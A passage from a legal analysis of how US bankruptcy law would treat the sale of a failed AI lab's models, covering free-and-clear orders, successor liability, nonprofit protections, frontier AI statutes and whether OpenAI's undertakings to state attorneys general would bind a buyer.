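Whether the estate can sell *licensed datasets* depends mainly on the licence and on whether the estate can assign it. *Scraped text* may be full of names and addresses, but it falls outside the Code's definition because the people concerned did not give the lab that information to obtain a product. Other privacy laws may still restrict its sale, and under Walsh's reasoning a bankrupt lab would have to obey them.

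*Weights* trained on all three are the hardest case, and no court is known to have ruled on them. Suppose a model can be prompted to repeat a user's name and home address from a conversation in its training data. An objector could argue that selling the weights transfers that information, just as selling an encrypted customer list would. The seller could reply that weights are not a record about any identified person, and that nobody can reliably search them for such a record.

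The objector's argument is reasonable if testers can extract the information from the model. But it would apply only to details that consumers had given the lab, not to the much larger body of scraped text, and only if the privacy policy forbade the transfer. Even a successful objection might lead only to an order to filter the model's outputs or retrain it. A buyer could comply with that order and still remove the model's safeguards against helping someone build a weapon.

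### Privacy promises and safety promises

| Source of enforcement | Customer privacy | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 363(b)(1), along with state laws on transfers | No equivalent rule in the Bankruptcy Code |
| Officer | The privacy ombudsman | None |
| State officials | The FTC and attorneys general, using consumer-protection and privacy laws | For OpenAI, two attorneys general with negotiated undertakings; for other labs, fewer laws to invoke |
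| Identifiable people | Customers, who can object, delete their data and sometimes claim as creditors | Mostly the general public, with no individual right at stake |

The officials seem to have mattered most. The FTC obtained the Toysmart conditions before Congress created the ombudsman role, and in 23andMe the court declined to impose the ombudsman's main recommendation. The states did not win in court either, but their objections gave 23andMe and TTAM a reason to offer concessions before the hearing. A lab's creditors and buyer would have less reason to bargain over safety if nobody at the hearing could threaten to delay the sale.

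OpenAI comes closest to having such an objector. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could rely on undertakings that OpenAI gave them directly, which might put them in a stronger position than California had in 23andMe. They would do best to ask for specific terms, such as requiring the buyer to delete data on request or barring it from publishing the weights. A judge can easily write such terms into a sale order and can later tell whether the buyer has complied.

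## What a free and clear order removes, and what still binds the buyer

Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code allows the estate to sell a lab's models "free and clear of any interest in such property", though customer data has its own rule in the Code. A sale order on those terms can remove a lender's lien or an injured customer's claim. Most charter limits never attached to the models, so the order does not need to remove them. But no sale order can exempt the buyer from laws that govern its own conduct.

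### The five conditions

For each interest it wants to clear, the estate must meet at least one of the five conditions in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 363*:

- *Other law permits it.* Law outside bankruptcy would allow a sale free of the interest.
- *The holder consents.* Goodwin calls this the most common route. A lender usually agrees on condition that its lien moves to the sale proceeds.
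- *The price is high enough.* The interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens on the property. A $10 billion bid for models securing $6 billion of loans would qualify.
- *The interest is in genuine dispute.* Creditors might argue, for example, that a lender never filed the public notice its lien required.
- *Money would do.* A court could compel the holder to accept payment instead of the interest.

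Courts disagree about whether the value of a lien is the whole debt it secures or only the part that the collateral can cover. The difference matters whenever a lab owes more than its models are worth.

Consent to a sale can bind lenders who oppose it. When the carmaker Chrysler sold its business in 2009, Indiana pension funds that held some of its senior secured debt objected. Their loan agreements let the majority debtholders direct an agent, who directed the trustee holding the collateral. The Second Circuit held that the trustee's consent therefore bound the funds (*In re Chrysler, LLC*, 2009). Under similar loan terms, the majority could outvote a mission-minded investor that bought a small share of a lab's secured loan.

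Anyone with an interest in the property can also ask for adequate protection, such as a cash payment or a replacement lien. The holder must first prove that the interest exists and how far it extends, as a mission trust claiming a right in a lab's weights would have to do. The estate must then prove that the protection is adequate.

Congress has made a few exceptions to the rule that buyers can take assets free and clear. For example, someone who buys consumer loans in a section 363 sale remains subject to the borrowers' claims and defences, as if the sale had taken place outside bankruptcy. Congress could write a similar rule for safety commitments attached to AI models, but section 363 doesn't contain one.

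### The meaning of "interest"

The Code does not define "interest". On a narrow reading, the term covers only rights in the property itself, such as liens. An Ohio bankruptcy court took this view in 1987, reasoning that people with injury claims against a company have no specific interest in its property.

The meaning of "interest" in section 363(f) matters because of *successor liability*. A buyer of assets does not normally take on the seller's debts, but state law makes exceptions, for instance when the buyer is little more than a continuation of the seller. If successor liability claims are not interests, the court has no power under section 363(f) to remove them.

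The leading case for a broad reading concerned Trans World Airlines, which had placed flight attendants on leave as soon as they became pregnant. It settled their discrimination lawsuits in 1995 by promising ten travel vouchers for each covered pregnancy. About 2,053 women received an average of 25 vouchers each, and most saved them for retirement. American Airlines then agreed to buy the bankrupt airline's assets for $742 million. The sale order freed American from the vouchers and from 29 discrimination charges pending before the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

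The Third Circuit upheld that order in 2003, reasoning that the claims arose from the assets because the airline would not have employed the attendants if it had not invested in an airline business. The court also noted that the third statutory condition applies when an interest "is a lien", which implies that there are other kinds of interest. The fifth condition allowed the sale because a liquidation would have turned the vouchers and charges into dollar claims.

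The connection between the claims and the assets is loose, since almost any claim against a company arises from something it owns. Scholars have disputed the reading for years. *Successor Liability Issues Within § 363(f)* cites a 2010 article by Rachel Corcoran whose title states that such claims are not interests in property. A practical argument for the reading is that if the attendants could pursue American, they would recover more than other unsecured creditors, who could be paid only from the sale proceeds.

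The decision binds bankruptcy judges in Delaware, so a lab's opponents would probably have to work within it. It should also worry officials who hold promises from a lab. The agency that enforces federal discrimination law objected in its own name and lost, because all it had were claims against the seller.

The Second Circuit adopted the broad reading in *Chrysler*, where people injured by defective cars wanted to sue the new company. The court did not decide whether the order could bar claims by people who had not yet been injured. The ruling is no longer binding because the Supreme Court vacated it as moot in December 2009, as a later Second Circuit order records. The Second Circuit adopted the broad reading again in 2016, with clearer limits.

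### General Motors and the limits of the broad reading

General Motors sold its business to a new company, "New GM", in 2009. In February 2014 New GM began recalling older cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Owners sued, and New GM argued that the sale order protected it. The order potentially barred an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion in claims for economic losses, as well as claims for accidents before the sale.

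The Second Circuit held in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016) that an order can clear a successor liability claim only if the claim flows from the seller's ownership of the assets. The claim must also be a right to payment that arose before the bankruptcy filing or resulted from the seller's conduct before then, and the claimant must have had some contact or relationship with the seller. The order covered accidents before the sale and losses to people who already owned the cars. It did not cover claims over later wrongdoing by the buyer, New GM, such as misleading statements about safety, or claims by people who bought used cars after the sale.

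Suppose a lab's model gives someone dangerous medical advice in March, and the lab sells the model in June. The sale order would probably leave that person with a claim only against the estate. But if the buyer keeps running the model and it harms a new user in July, the order should not protect the buyer, because the new user had no dealings with the old lab and the buyer chose to offer the model. Ordinary liability law would determine whether either person could win.

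Owners with ignition-switch claims did better in the General Motors case than the scope of the order would suggest, because the court refused to enforce it against them. The company knew, or should have known, about the switch before the sale, and federal law required it to keep the names and addresses of its cars' first owners. But it relied on published notices instead of writing to them, and the court held that due process required direct notice. Paul Hastings, a law firm, warns buyers that they may bear the risk of inadequate notice even though the seller normally handles the notices.

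An AI lab usually has an email address for each user. If the lab knew that a model had a serious defect and concealed it, the buyer might still face claims from users the lab had failed to notify. A careful bidder therefore has a financial reason to ask for incident reports and safety test results.

Buyers also face some risk in state courts. The Credit Slips blog post *§363(f) and Successor Liability* (2009) quotes Connecticut's objection to the Chrysler bankruptcy sale. The state argued that state courts need not enforce a sale order against a valid successor liability claim, and cited decisions from Alabama, New Jersey and New York. The New Jersey court had held a buyer liable as the successor to a product line despite a bankruptcy sale order.

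Defences can survive too. In 2000 the Third Circuit held that the right of recoupment, which lets someone subtract what they are owed from what they owe in the same transaction, is not an interest, so a free and clear sale does not remove it. If a buyer sued one of the lab's customers for unpaid fees, the customer could still subtract a refund that the lab owed under the same contract.

### Covenants, leases and licences

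Some restrictions on how an owner uses property have survived free and clear orders. DailyDAC describes a buyer who bought a golf course in a section 363 sale and wanted to redevelop it. The Eighth Circuit let neighbouring homeowners enforce an implied covenant that the land remain a golf course. In another case, a city kept its right to approve the operator of a car dealership, although the sale order expressly removed that right.

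The restriction in the second case resembles what a mission trust might want, the right to approve whoever runs a model. But both restrictions ran with land, meaning they bound each new owner. Property law has long recognised such restrictions on land, where a buyer can usually find them in public records. Courts have generally been unwilling to let sellers attach similar restrictions to other property, so a covenant on model weights would probably not bind a new owner.

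A free and clear sale can end a lease. In *Precision Indus v Qualitech Steel* (2003), a company held a lease on a warehouse owned by a bankrupt steelmaker and did not object when the steelmaker sold its property. The Seventh Circuit held that the sale had ended the lease, even though section 365 of the Code lets tenants stay when an estate rejects their lease. The court saw no conflict because selling property is not the same as rejecting a lease.

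Hayes, DiConza and colleagues (2019) report in *§ 363 Sale Issues* that the Ninth Circuit agreed with the Seventh Circuit in 2017, although many bankruptcy courts had protected tenants. A New York district court accepted the Seventh Circuit's reasoning in 2014 but let the tenant stay. It considered continued possession the right form of adequate protection because the lease was hard to value.

The same dispute affects companies that have licensed a copy of a lab's weights. Section 365(n) protects them if the estate rejects the licence, but the estate might instead sell the weights free and clear without rejecting it. In 2014, a New Jersey bankruptcy court refused to let a seller avoid section 365(n) this way, but the Seventh Circuit has treated a licence for future use of intellectual property as an interest that a sale can clear. A licensee should object before the hearing and ask for adequate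 protection, because the Seventh Circuit gave weight to the tenant's silence in *Qualitech*.

### Charter limits under the same test

A purpose clause is probably not an interest in property, because it governs what the company may do and gives nobody a right in the models. A stockholder could borrow the Third Circuit's language and argue that the clause is "connected to" the models because it limits how the company uses them. Even if the court agreed, the argument would not help the stockholder much, since the seller could then try to clear the clause under one of the five conditions. If the court disagreed, the stockholder would have nothing to assert against the buyer.

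The balancing duty and the right to appoint directors concern how the seller is run, so neither gives anyone a claim on the models themselves. A class vote is slightly more relevant to the sale because it limits the company's power to sell. But it is still a right against the company, and its holder has no claim on the models once the court has approved a transfer.

A contractual use covenant is harder to classify. Suppose a lab promises a foundation, in return for a grant, that it will never let anyone use its model for weapons research. If the lab goes bankrupt and its estate rejects the contract and sells the model, the foundation normally has only a claim for damages against the estate.

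The foundation might reply that no payment could make up for the misuse of a dangerous model. If a court agreed, the fifth condition would not apply, and the General Motors decision would help the buyer less because it concerned rights to payment. But the foundation would still have to explain why the seller's promise binds the buyer. The covenants on land survived because property law already bound later owners to them.

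OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware are similar, although the attorneys general could argue that enforcing them protects the public and does not collect a debt. The Trans World Airlines decision weakens that argument if they rely only on the seller's past obligations. They would have a better case if they could identify a law that the buyer itself would break.

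| Right or restraint | An interest in the models? | Position of the buyer | Decided or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause or balancing duty | Probably not | Not bound | Inferred |
| Class vote or right to appoint directors | Probably not | Not bound | Inferred |
| Published safety policy | No | Not bound | Inferred |
| Undertaking to a state official | Unclear | Probably not bound unless the order preserves it | Inferred |
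| Contractual use covenant | Probably not | Not bound unless it takes over the contract | Inferred |
| Lien on the weights | Yes | Takes the weights without the lien if a condition holds | Decided for liens generally |
| Licence the lab granted to others | Probably | May take the weights without the licence if the licensee stays silent | Decided for other property; courts disagree |
| Licence the lab holds from another firm | No; it limits what the estate can sell | Needs a valid assignment or its own licence | Decided for older technologies |
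| Claim for harm before the sale | Yes, if it flows from the assets | Protected if the claimant had proper notice | Decided for cars and airlines |
| Claim for the buyer's own conduct | No | Liable | Decided for cars |
| Statute governing the buyer's conduct | No | Bound | Decided in principle; inferred for AI laws |

### Law that binds the estate before a sale

A bankrupt lab must still comply with regulations while it looks for a buyer. Section 959(b) of title 28 requires a trustee or debtor in possession to manage property according to valid state law, as its owner would have to. The automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, has an exception for governments enforcing their police or regulatory powers. California could therefore seek an order requiring a bankrupt lab to publish a safety report, but it would have to collect any fine through the bankruptcy claims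 process.

If nobody wants to buy a model, the estate can normally abandon it, provided it is burdensome or has little value. Abandonment usually returns the model to the company, which may by then have no money or staff to look after it.

The Supreme Court limited a trustee's power to abandon property in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil processor, had contaminated oil at sites in New York and New Jersey, including about 70,000 gallons in deteriorating containers at the New York site. The trustee abandoned that site, which then lost its guards and fire-suppression system. The Court held 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. It added that a speculative future violation does not bar abandonment.

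A state might use *Midlantic* to stop an estate from abandoning servers that hold dangerous model weights. It would need to identify a law that the abandonment would violate and show that the danger was more than speculative. Evidence that thieves had already tried to copy the weights would help. The trustee could reply that no theft was imminent and that the state had no rule against leaving a model in storage.

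The dispute should be easier to resolve than one over waste oil, because an estate can delete weights cheaply. A judge could order the estate to delete every copy or to pay for secure storage until someone takes responsibility for the model. Deletion would end the security risk, but it would also break a promise like Anthropic's to preserve its old models.

### Frontier AI laws that reach the buyer

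After closing, the buyer must obey the laws that apply to its own business. Goodwin notes that buyers in regulated industries still need the usual approvals. Sale orders often confirm this by preserving the government's "police and regulatory" power, but a vague clause can lead to disputes about what it covers. Chrysler's sale order had such a clause, and years later the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York decided that it needed a trial to determine what the clause meant. Officials who want a particular law to keep applying should ask that the order name it.

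California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, broadly those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers of any size must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

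SB 53 defines a developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large competitor would probably already qualify through its own models. A new company that only bought and ran the weights might not, although it could qualify if it trained the model further. Even then, it could fall below the revenue threshold in its first year unless it had large affiliates. A sale could therefore move a model from a regulated lab to an owner with few duties under the law.

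The law also leaves most of the content of a safety framework to the developer. A buyer that qualifies must follow a framework, but it can write its own and would not have to adopt the seller's testing standards or promises to pause.

Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, anyone who received all of a developer's intellectual property rights in a frontier model would take on the developer's duties. That clause is a useful template for any state that wants its law to keep applying after a model's weights are transferred. New York later brought the Act closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whether the New York law or Illinois's frontier legislation covers a buyer depends on the same questions of who counts as a developer and how large the company must be.

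The European Union's AI Act regulates the "provider" that places a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name. A buyer that rebranded the lab's model and offered it in Europe would probably count as a provider. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are more demanding than California's, but a buyer that used the model only inside its own American business might avoid them.

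### Foreign buyers and antitrust review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a transaction that gives a foreign person control of an American business. Its rules exclude purchases of assets that do not amount to a business. A foreign bidder for the weights alone could argue that this exclusion applies. The argument seems weak for a leading model, because the weights and the code needed to run them could support a business. It would be weaker still if the bidder also took on staff and customers.

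The Committee has 45 days for its initial review and can spend another 45 on an investigation, after which the President has 15 days to decide. That could take longer than the auction, so a foreign bid may look risky to a seller that is running out of cash. The Committee can still clear a foreign buyer, as it did in 2013 when the Chinese company Wanxiang bought A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker. An American company bought A123's military business separately.

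Export controls apply to the technology as well as the buyer. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the seller might need a licence before showing a foreign bidder its training code. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. A seller would need to check the current rules before opening its files to foreign bidders.

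Antitrust review is faster than usual in bankruptcy. The U.S. Code sets a 15-day waiting period after the agencies receive the filing, although the agencies or the court can extend it. A merger between two leading labs might well need the longer review, but that review would assess competition, not safety.

### Undoing a completed sale

An opponent who loses at the sale hearing can appeal, but unless a court stays the sale, section 363(m) protects a good-faith buyer, even one that knew about the appeal.

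The time to seek a stay can be very short. In the Canoo case, the bankruptcy judge waived the usual 14-day wait, and the sale closed two days after the order. Courts considering a stay also weigh the harm from delay. Chrysler was losing nearly $100 million in value each day, according to the bankruptcy court, and its partner Fiat had set a closing deadline two weeks after the sale order. An AI lab could also argue that delay would reduce its value if its researchers were leaving and competitors were releasing better models.

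Some appeals can still go ahead after closing. In Canoo, a competitor called Harbinger challenged only a clause that gave the buyer a veto over the settlement of a trade secrets lawsuit. Noreika held that section 363(m) did not prevent her from hearing the appeal, because a court might be able to change that clause without undoing the sale. She then upheld the clause. But in the General Motors case, *In re Motors Liquidation*, a New York district court dismissed a 2010 appeal by injured people as moot because the sale had closed, even though they challenged only the free and clear terms.

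A mission trust would therefore do better to challenge one clause than the whole sale. Even so, an appeal asking the court to add safety conditions would face a serious obstacle, because the buyer could argue it would have paid less for a restricted model.

The Supreme Court slightly weakened section 363(m) in *MOAC Mall Holdings LLC v. Transform Holdco LLC* (2023) by holding that the provision does not limit a court's jurisdiction. A buyer can therefore lose its protection by failing to raise it properly, though a well-advised buyer is unlikely to make that mistake.

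In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court vacated the appellate judgment, but its order did not undo the sale or return the assets. The federal government had urged the Court not to take the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indiana State Police Pension Trust v. Chrysler LLC* described section 363(m) as an "express prohibition" on changes that affect a completed sale's validity.

A court can undo a sale if bidders agreed among themselves to control the price, but section 363(n) gives that remedy to the trustee. Someone who never received proper notice may escape the effect of the order without trying to undo the sale, as the car owners in the General Motors litigation did.

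The federal government has more power when the buyer is foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment can review a deal after closing if the parties never submitted it, and the President can order the buyer to divest. That order would not be an appeal from the bankruptcy court, so section 363(m) should not prevent it. The order might still come too late, because a buyer can copy a model before giving it up.

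## When a nonprofit sells or holds control

The Bankruptcy Code gives a nonprofit's mission more protection than a company's. A charity that sells its property in bankruptcy must follow the same state law on nonprofit assets that would apply outside bankruptcy. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it, but a for-profit company now runs the business, so these rules would probably not govern a sale of its models. OpenAI's written promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware might get those officials a hearing in the bankruptcy court but are unlikely to bind a buyer.

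### Special rules for nonprofit debtors

The rules apply to a corporation that is not a "moneyed, business, or commercial corporation". Courts have generally read that phrase to mean nonprofits, according to Hollander and Elliott, two bankruptcy lawyers writing in Nonprofit Quarterly. Five provisions matter here:

- *Involuntary petitions.* Under section 303 of the Code, creditors cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy.
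- *Liquidation.* Under section 1112(c), a court cannot move a nonprofit's case from chapter 11 to chapter 7 unless the nonprofit asks.
- *Sales.* Section 363(d)(1) allows a nonprofit's estate to sell property only in accordance with the non-bankruptcy law on transfers by nonprofits.
- *Transfers to non-charities.* Under section 541(f), a tax-exempt charity can transfer property to an entity that is not one only on the conditions that would apply outside bankruptcy.
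- *Plans.* Section 1129(a)(16) applies the non-bankruptcy law on nonprofit transfers to a chapter 11 plan.

Congress added the three provisions on transfers in a 2005 Act. Under that Act, the attorney general of a state where the nonprofit is incorporated or does business may be heard on these transfers. But the Act does not require any other court to approve them, so the bankruptcy judge applies the state's test.

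Hollander and Elliott note that creditors can still ask the court to replace a nonprofit's management with a trustee, and that a plan to liquidate the nonprofit can follow. But *Selling Unusual Assets in Bankruptcy and Their Tax Aspects* (Calder, Chavez-Ruark and colleagues, 2015) lists limits on which of a nonprofit's assets enter the estate. For example, a grant that a donor restricted to safety research might stay out.

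### What a lab gives up as a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation appears to fall outside all five provisions, although no court is known to have ruled on this. It is a for-profit company, not a tax-exempt charity, so section 541(f) plainly does not cover it. A lab that sells subscriptions to its models is a business, even if it argues that its public mission makes it more than one.

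| Question | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Can creditors start the bankruptcy? | No | Yes, if they meet the usual tests |
| Can creditors have the case moved to chapter 7? | No | Yes, if they show cause |
| Does state law on nonprofit assets govern a sale? | Yes | No |
| Can the seller prefer a lower bid for the sake of its mission? | Courts have allowed it | Unsettled |
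| Can a state attorney general be heard on the sale? | Yes, under the 2005 Act | Only on some other basis |

A nonprofit also has a better chance of keeping its board. When a company reorganises, creditors who vote against the plan can usually stop stockholders from keeping their shares unless the creditors are paid in full. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and Hollander and Elliott report that its managers can often stay in control even if creditors object.

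OpenAI probably gave up most of these protections in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research, rather than in the 2025 restructuring. Anthropic never had them, because it has always been a for-profit company.

### HHH Choices: two bids for a retirement community

The nonprofit Hebrew Hospital Senior Housing ran Westchester Meadows, a New York retirement community with a care facility on site. Residents paid entrance fees, and some contracts promised a 90% refund when the resident left or died. By August 2016 the nonprofit was losing about $2 million a year and could not operate much beyond the end of September. Its bankruptcy was one of several that the court handled together under the name HHH Choices Health Plan.

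The board wanted to sell to Bethel Methodist Home, but the creditors' committee preferred Focus, a joint venture of investment and healthcare firms. Focus offered about $1 million more in cash, according to Ferdinands and Dutson's *When Cash Might Not Be King*.

| Term | Bethel | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Care facility | Keep it open | Close it, and pay residents with lifetime-care contracts for care elsewhere |
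| Refunds under lifetime-care contracts | Up to 100%, partly when the unit resold and partly if Bethel met financial targets | 65% at closing |
| Refunds under other contracts | Up to 100%, on the same terms | 100% at closing |
| Short-term care under other contracts | Continue it | End it without compensation |
| General unsecured creditors | Slightly less | Probably slightly more |

New York's attorney general wrote to the court that the highest price is not the best offer unless the bidder can show that the sale will further the charity's mission. The committee responded on both mission and money, arguing that Bethel's business would fail and residents would lose their care and their refunds.

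Wiles (2016), in *Bench Decision Regarding Debtor's Sale Motion*, had to decide under a New York statute whether a sale was fair and reasonable to the corporation and whether it would promote the corporation's purposes or its members' interests. In earlier cases, courts had put the mission ahead of a higher price, but only where creditors faced no loss. In this case, creditors would not be paid in full.

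Wiles concluded that a court should balance all the considerations in a nonprofit's sale reasonably, with no fixed weight for any of them. He rejected the view that a charity's beneficiaries rank behind every creditor, as stockholders would, because otherwise creditors become involuntary donors. The New York statute, he reasoned, covers insolvent nonprofits and still lists the corporation's purposes as a factor. He also rejected the position in the attorney general's letter that the mission comes first, because a sale must be fair to the corporation and a nonprofit serves its purposes partly by paying its debts.

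He gave the board's choice only limited deference. The board's advisers had told it that the mission could prevail once the sale covered secured, administrative and priority claims. The board had not worked out what the remaining creditors would lose. It had checked whether Bethel could complete the purchase but not whether Bethel could afford to run the community afterwards.

Bethel won anyway, largely on evidence that emerged at the hearing. The committee's own adviser had found Bethel's cost savings reasonable. Bethel's lender testified that even its pessimistic projections had Bethel paying all the refunds by the end of the eighth year. Wiles found that the difference for general unsecured creditors was "negligible, at most", and that Bethel's plan fitted the mission better. He also treated residents' right to care near their homes and friends as part of what the nonprofit owed them as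 creditors, although that right was hard to price.

The decision supports sacrificing a modest amount of money for a mission. Wiles said he might have weighed the bids differently if the financial effects had been larger. If unsecured creditors bore the whole loss, the decision would give little support to a nonprofit lab that wanted to accept $9 billion from a careful buyer over $10 billion from a careless one. The lab would at least need to calculate that loss and show that its preferred buyer could pay for computing and security for years after closing.

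Wiles could also treat part of the mission as a debt, because the residents had contracts for care. But few people who would be harmed by the misuse of an AI model have a contract with the lab that made it.

### United Healthcare: deference to a charity's board

A federal district court in New Jersey had given a charity's board more freedom in 1997. United Healthcare System owned a children's hospital, and several bidders wanted its assets. The board chose St. Barnabas, the only bidder that promised to keep the hospital open, although its offer was not the highest. The bankruptcy court refused to approve the sale, finding that the board had not exercised sound business judgment.

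The district court reversed. As Ferdinands and Dutson describe the ruling, a court must not apply the "highest and best" test mechanically to a nonprofit, and the board had a fiduciary duty to maintain the hospital's legacy. Wiles accepted the case as support for considering the mission but found little guidance in it on how much weight the mission should get. The ruling predates the 2005 provisions, so it rests on the ordinary business-judgment test for section 363 sales. A public benefit corporation could therefore cite it, but would have to explain why its directors' duties resemble a charity's.

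Hollander and Elliott go further than Wiles, arguing in Nonprofit Quarterly that the board of an insolvent nonprofit must stay true to its mission and could be liable for abandoning it to raise more money. They reason that anyone who contracts with a nonprofit knows what it is for. That argument is fair to a bank that lent to a charity, but much less fair to an elderly resident waiting for an entrance-fee refund or to someone the charity injured.

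Bidders can use these cases too. Ferdinands and Dutson advise them to write commitments to continue services into the purchase contract, and to ask for the stalking horse's fee to be calculated on promised spending as well as the bid. A 3% fee on an $80 million bid with $20 million of promised investment would then be $3 million instead of $2.4 million. A bidder for a nonprofit lab could ask for the fee to include money it promised to spend on protecting the weights in the same way.

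### Verity Health: state conditions on a charity's hospitals

Verity Health System, a nonprofit that ran six hospitals in California, filed for bankruptcy in Los Angeles in August 2018. California law lets the attorney general attach conditions when a nonprofit sells a hospital, such as a requirement to keep its emergency room open for several years. Section 363(d)(1) suggests that such conditions should apply in bankruptcy too. The bankruptcy judge nevertheless concluded that they were interests in the hospitals, which a free and clear sale could remove.

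Verity's largest sale fell through despite this approach. Strategic Global Management had agreed to buy four of the hospitals but did not complete the purchase in December 2019, and St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles shut early the next year. A single bankruptcy judge issued the rulings, and anyone relying on them should first check whether later orders withdrew or limited them.

Verity is a warning for officials who hold promises from an AI lab. California's conditions there rested on a statute about the sale of the hospitals. OpenAI's promises mostly concern how a company governs itself, so they are less closely connected to the property a buyer would want.

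### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and its special stock

The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed in October 2025. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion, and Not For Private Gain (2026) put it close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation's control comes from its separate Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole 26% and still control the board.

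Other stockholders also have some power over the board. They can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

The Class N stock also gives its holder a veto over sales, separate from the clause protecting the holder against changes to the company's rules. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for "any sale of material assets" of the group. Stream TV's controlling family enforced the same kind of class vote in the Delaware Supreme Court. Outside bankruptcy, the veto should stop OpenAI Group's board from selling the models without the Foundation's consent.

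The veto, like Stream TV's class vote, probably cannot stop a foreclosure or a court-approved bankruptcy sale. Because OpenAI Group's certificate dates from 2025, Delaware's 2023 amendment probably also exempts some negotiated transfers to secured lenders, unless the certificate expressly covers them.

A further difficulty with the veto is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If OpenAI Group went bankrupt, those nine would be seeking the best price for its creditors while deciding whether the Foundation should object to the sale. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, serve only on the Foundation's board.

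### Whom the 2025 undertakings bind

The California memorandum applies only to its two parties, the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. It defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries, so California could argue that OpenAI Group is also bound. California could not make that argument about a company that bought the models, and no clause requires a buyer to take on the promises.

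Several of the promises depend on separate contracts between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. One gives the Foundation's safety and security committee an effective right of approval over OpenAI Group's safety decisions. Another gives the Foundation free access to OpenAI Group's research, models and staff, and bars anyone from ending the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. In bankruptcy, OpenAI Group's estate could probably reject both contracts despite the consent requirement, and the buyer could decline to take them over.

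If the access agreement licenses intellectual property, section 365(n) could let the Foundation keep using the models as they stood before the bankruptcy. The Foundation could then study those models for dangers, but it could not control what the buyer did with the same models.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The list does not mention a sale of assets. Even if a sale of all the models counted as a change of control, the Foundation would owe notice only before consenting, and a bankruptcy court could approve the sale without its consent. The comparable promise to Delaware covers "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

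| Right or undertaking | Whom it binds | Would it bind a buyer of the models? | Does it help an official object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's 26% stake | Nobody; it is an investment | No | A little, as a charitable asset that the sale could wipe out |
| Power to appoint directors | OpenAI Group | No | Indirectly, because officials supervise how the Foundation uses it |
| Approval of asset sales | OpenAI Group, outside bankruptcy | No | Yes, as a right of the charity that the sale would override |
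| Mission-only duty on safety and security | OpenAI Group's directors | No | Yes, if those directors ignored safety in choosing a buyer |
| Safety committee's approval right | OpenAI Group, by contract | Only if the buyer takes the contract | Yes, if the Foundation failed to defend it |
| Free access to research and models | OpenAI Group, by contract | Probably not, though existing licence rights may survive | A little |
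| Notice to California | The Foundation | No | Only if the sale triggers it |

### How the attorneys general could object

The attorneys general of Delaware and California would both have a good argument for being heard, even though the 2005 Act's provision on nonprofit transfers probably would not apply to OpenAI Group. In chapter 11, any "party in interest" may raise an issue. The Delaware Department of Justice says that its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in that state. OpenAI Group could reply that neither official supervises a for-profit company, but a judge would probably hear them because the sale would affect a charity's stock and voting rights.

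They could raise this objection, but winning it would be harder. They could not easily argue that the models themselves are charitable property, because the Foundation received stock in the restructuring and neither state objected to the terms. The Foundation's financial interest could even work against the mission, because it favors the highest bid. If OpenAI Group could not pay its creditors, the stock would probably be worth nothing anyway.

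The officials might do better to press the Foundation. As a stockholder, it has its own right to object, and its directors owe duties to the mission and the public. If the directors stayed silent while OpenAI Group sold its models to a reckless buyer, either attorney general could accuse them of breaching those duties. California could also sue for breach of the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, the court named in the memorandum for disputes. That court could give orders to the Foundation, but the bankruptcy court would still control the sale.

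The nonprofit rules would apply in full if the Foundation went bankrupt. Its creditors could not start the case, and it could transfer its Class N stock to a for-profit buyer only on the conditions that state law would impose outside bankruptcy. The same conditions would apply to any models or research it owned directly. The memorandum refers to the intellectual property "of the NFP or the PBC as the case may be" (the nonprofit or the public benefit corporation), so the Foundation may own some.

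## Choosing the buyer: price against mission

In HHH Choices, the judge let a bankrupt nonprofit's mission count in the choice of buyer. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are for-profit public benefit corporations, and no court appears to have decided whether such a company, once bankrupt, may accept a lower price from a buyer that promises to keep its charter restrictions. It probably may if the difference is small or the creditors who would bear the loss agree, but a court is unlikely to require it to.

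### The duty to get the best price

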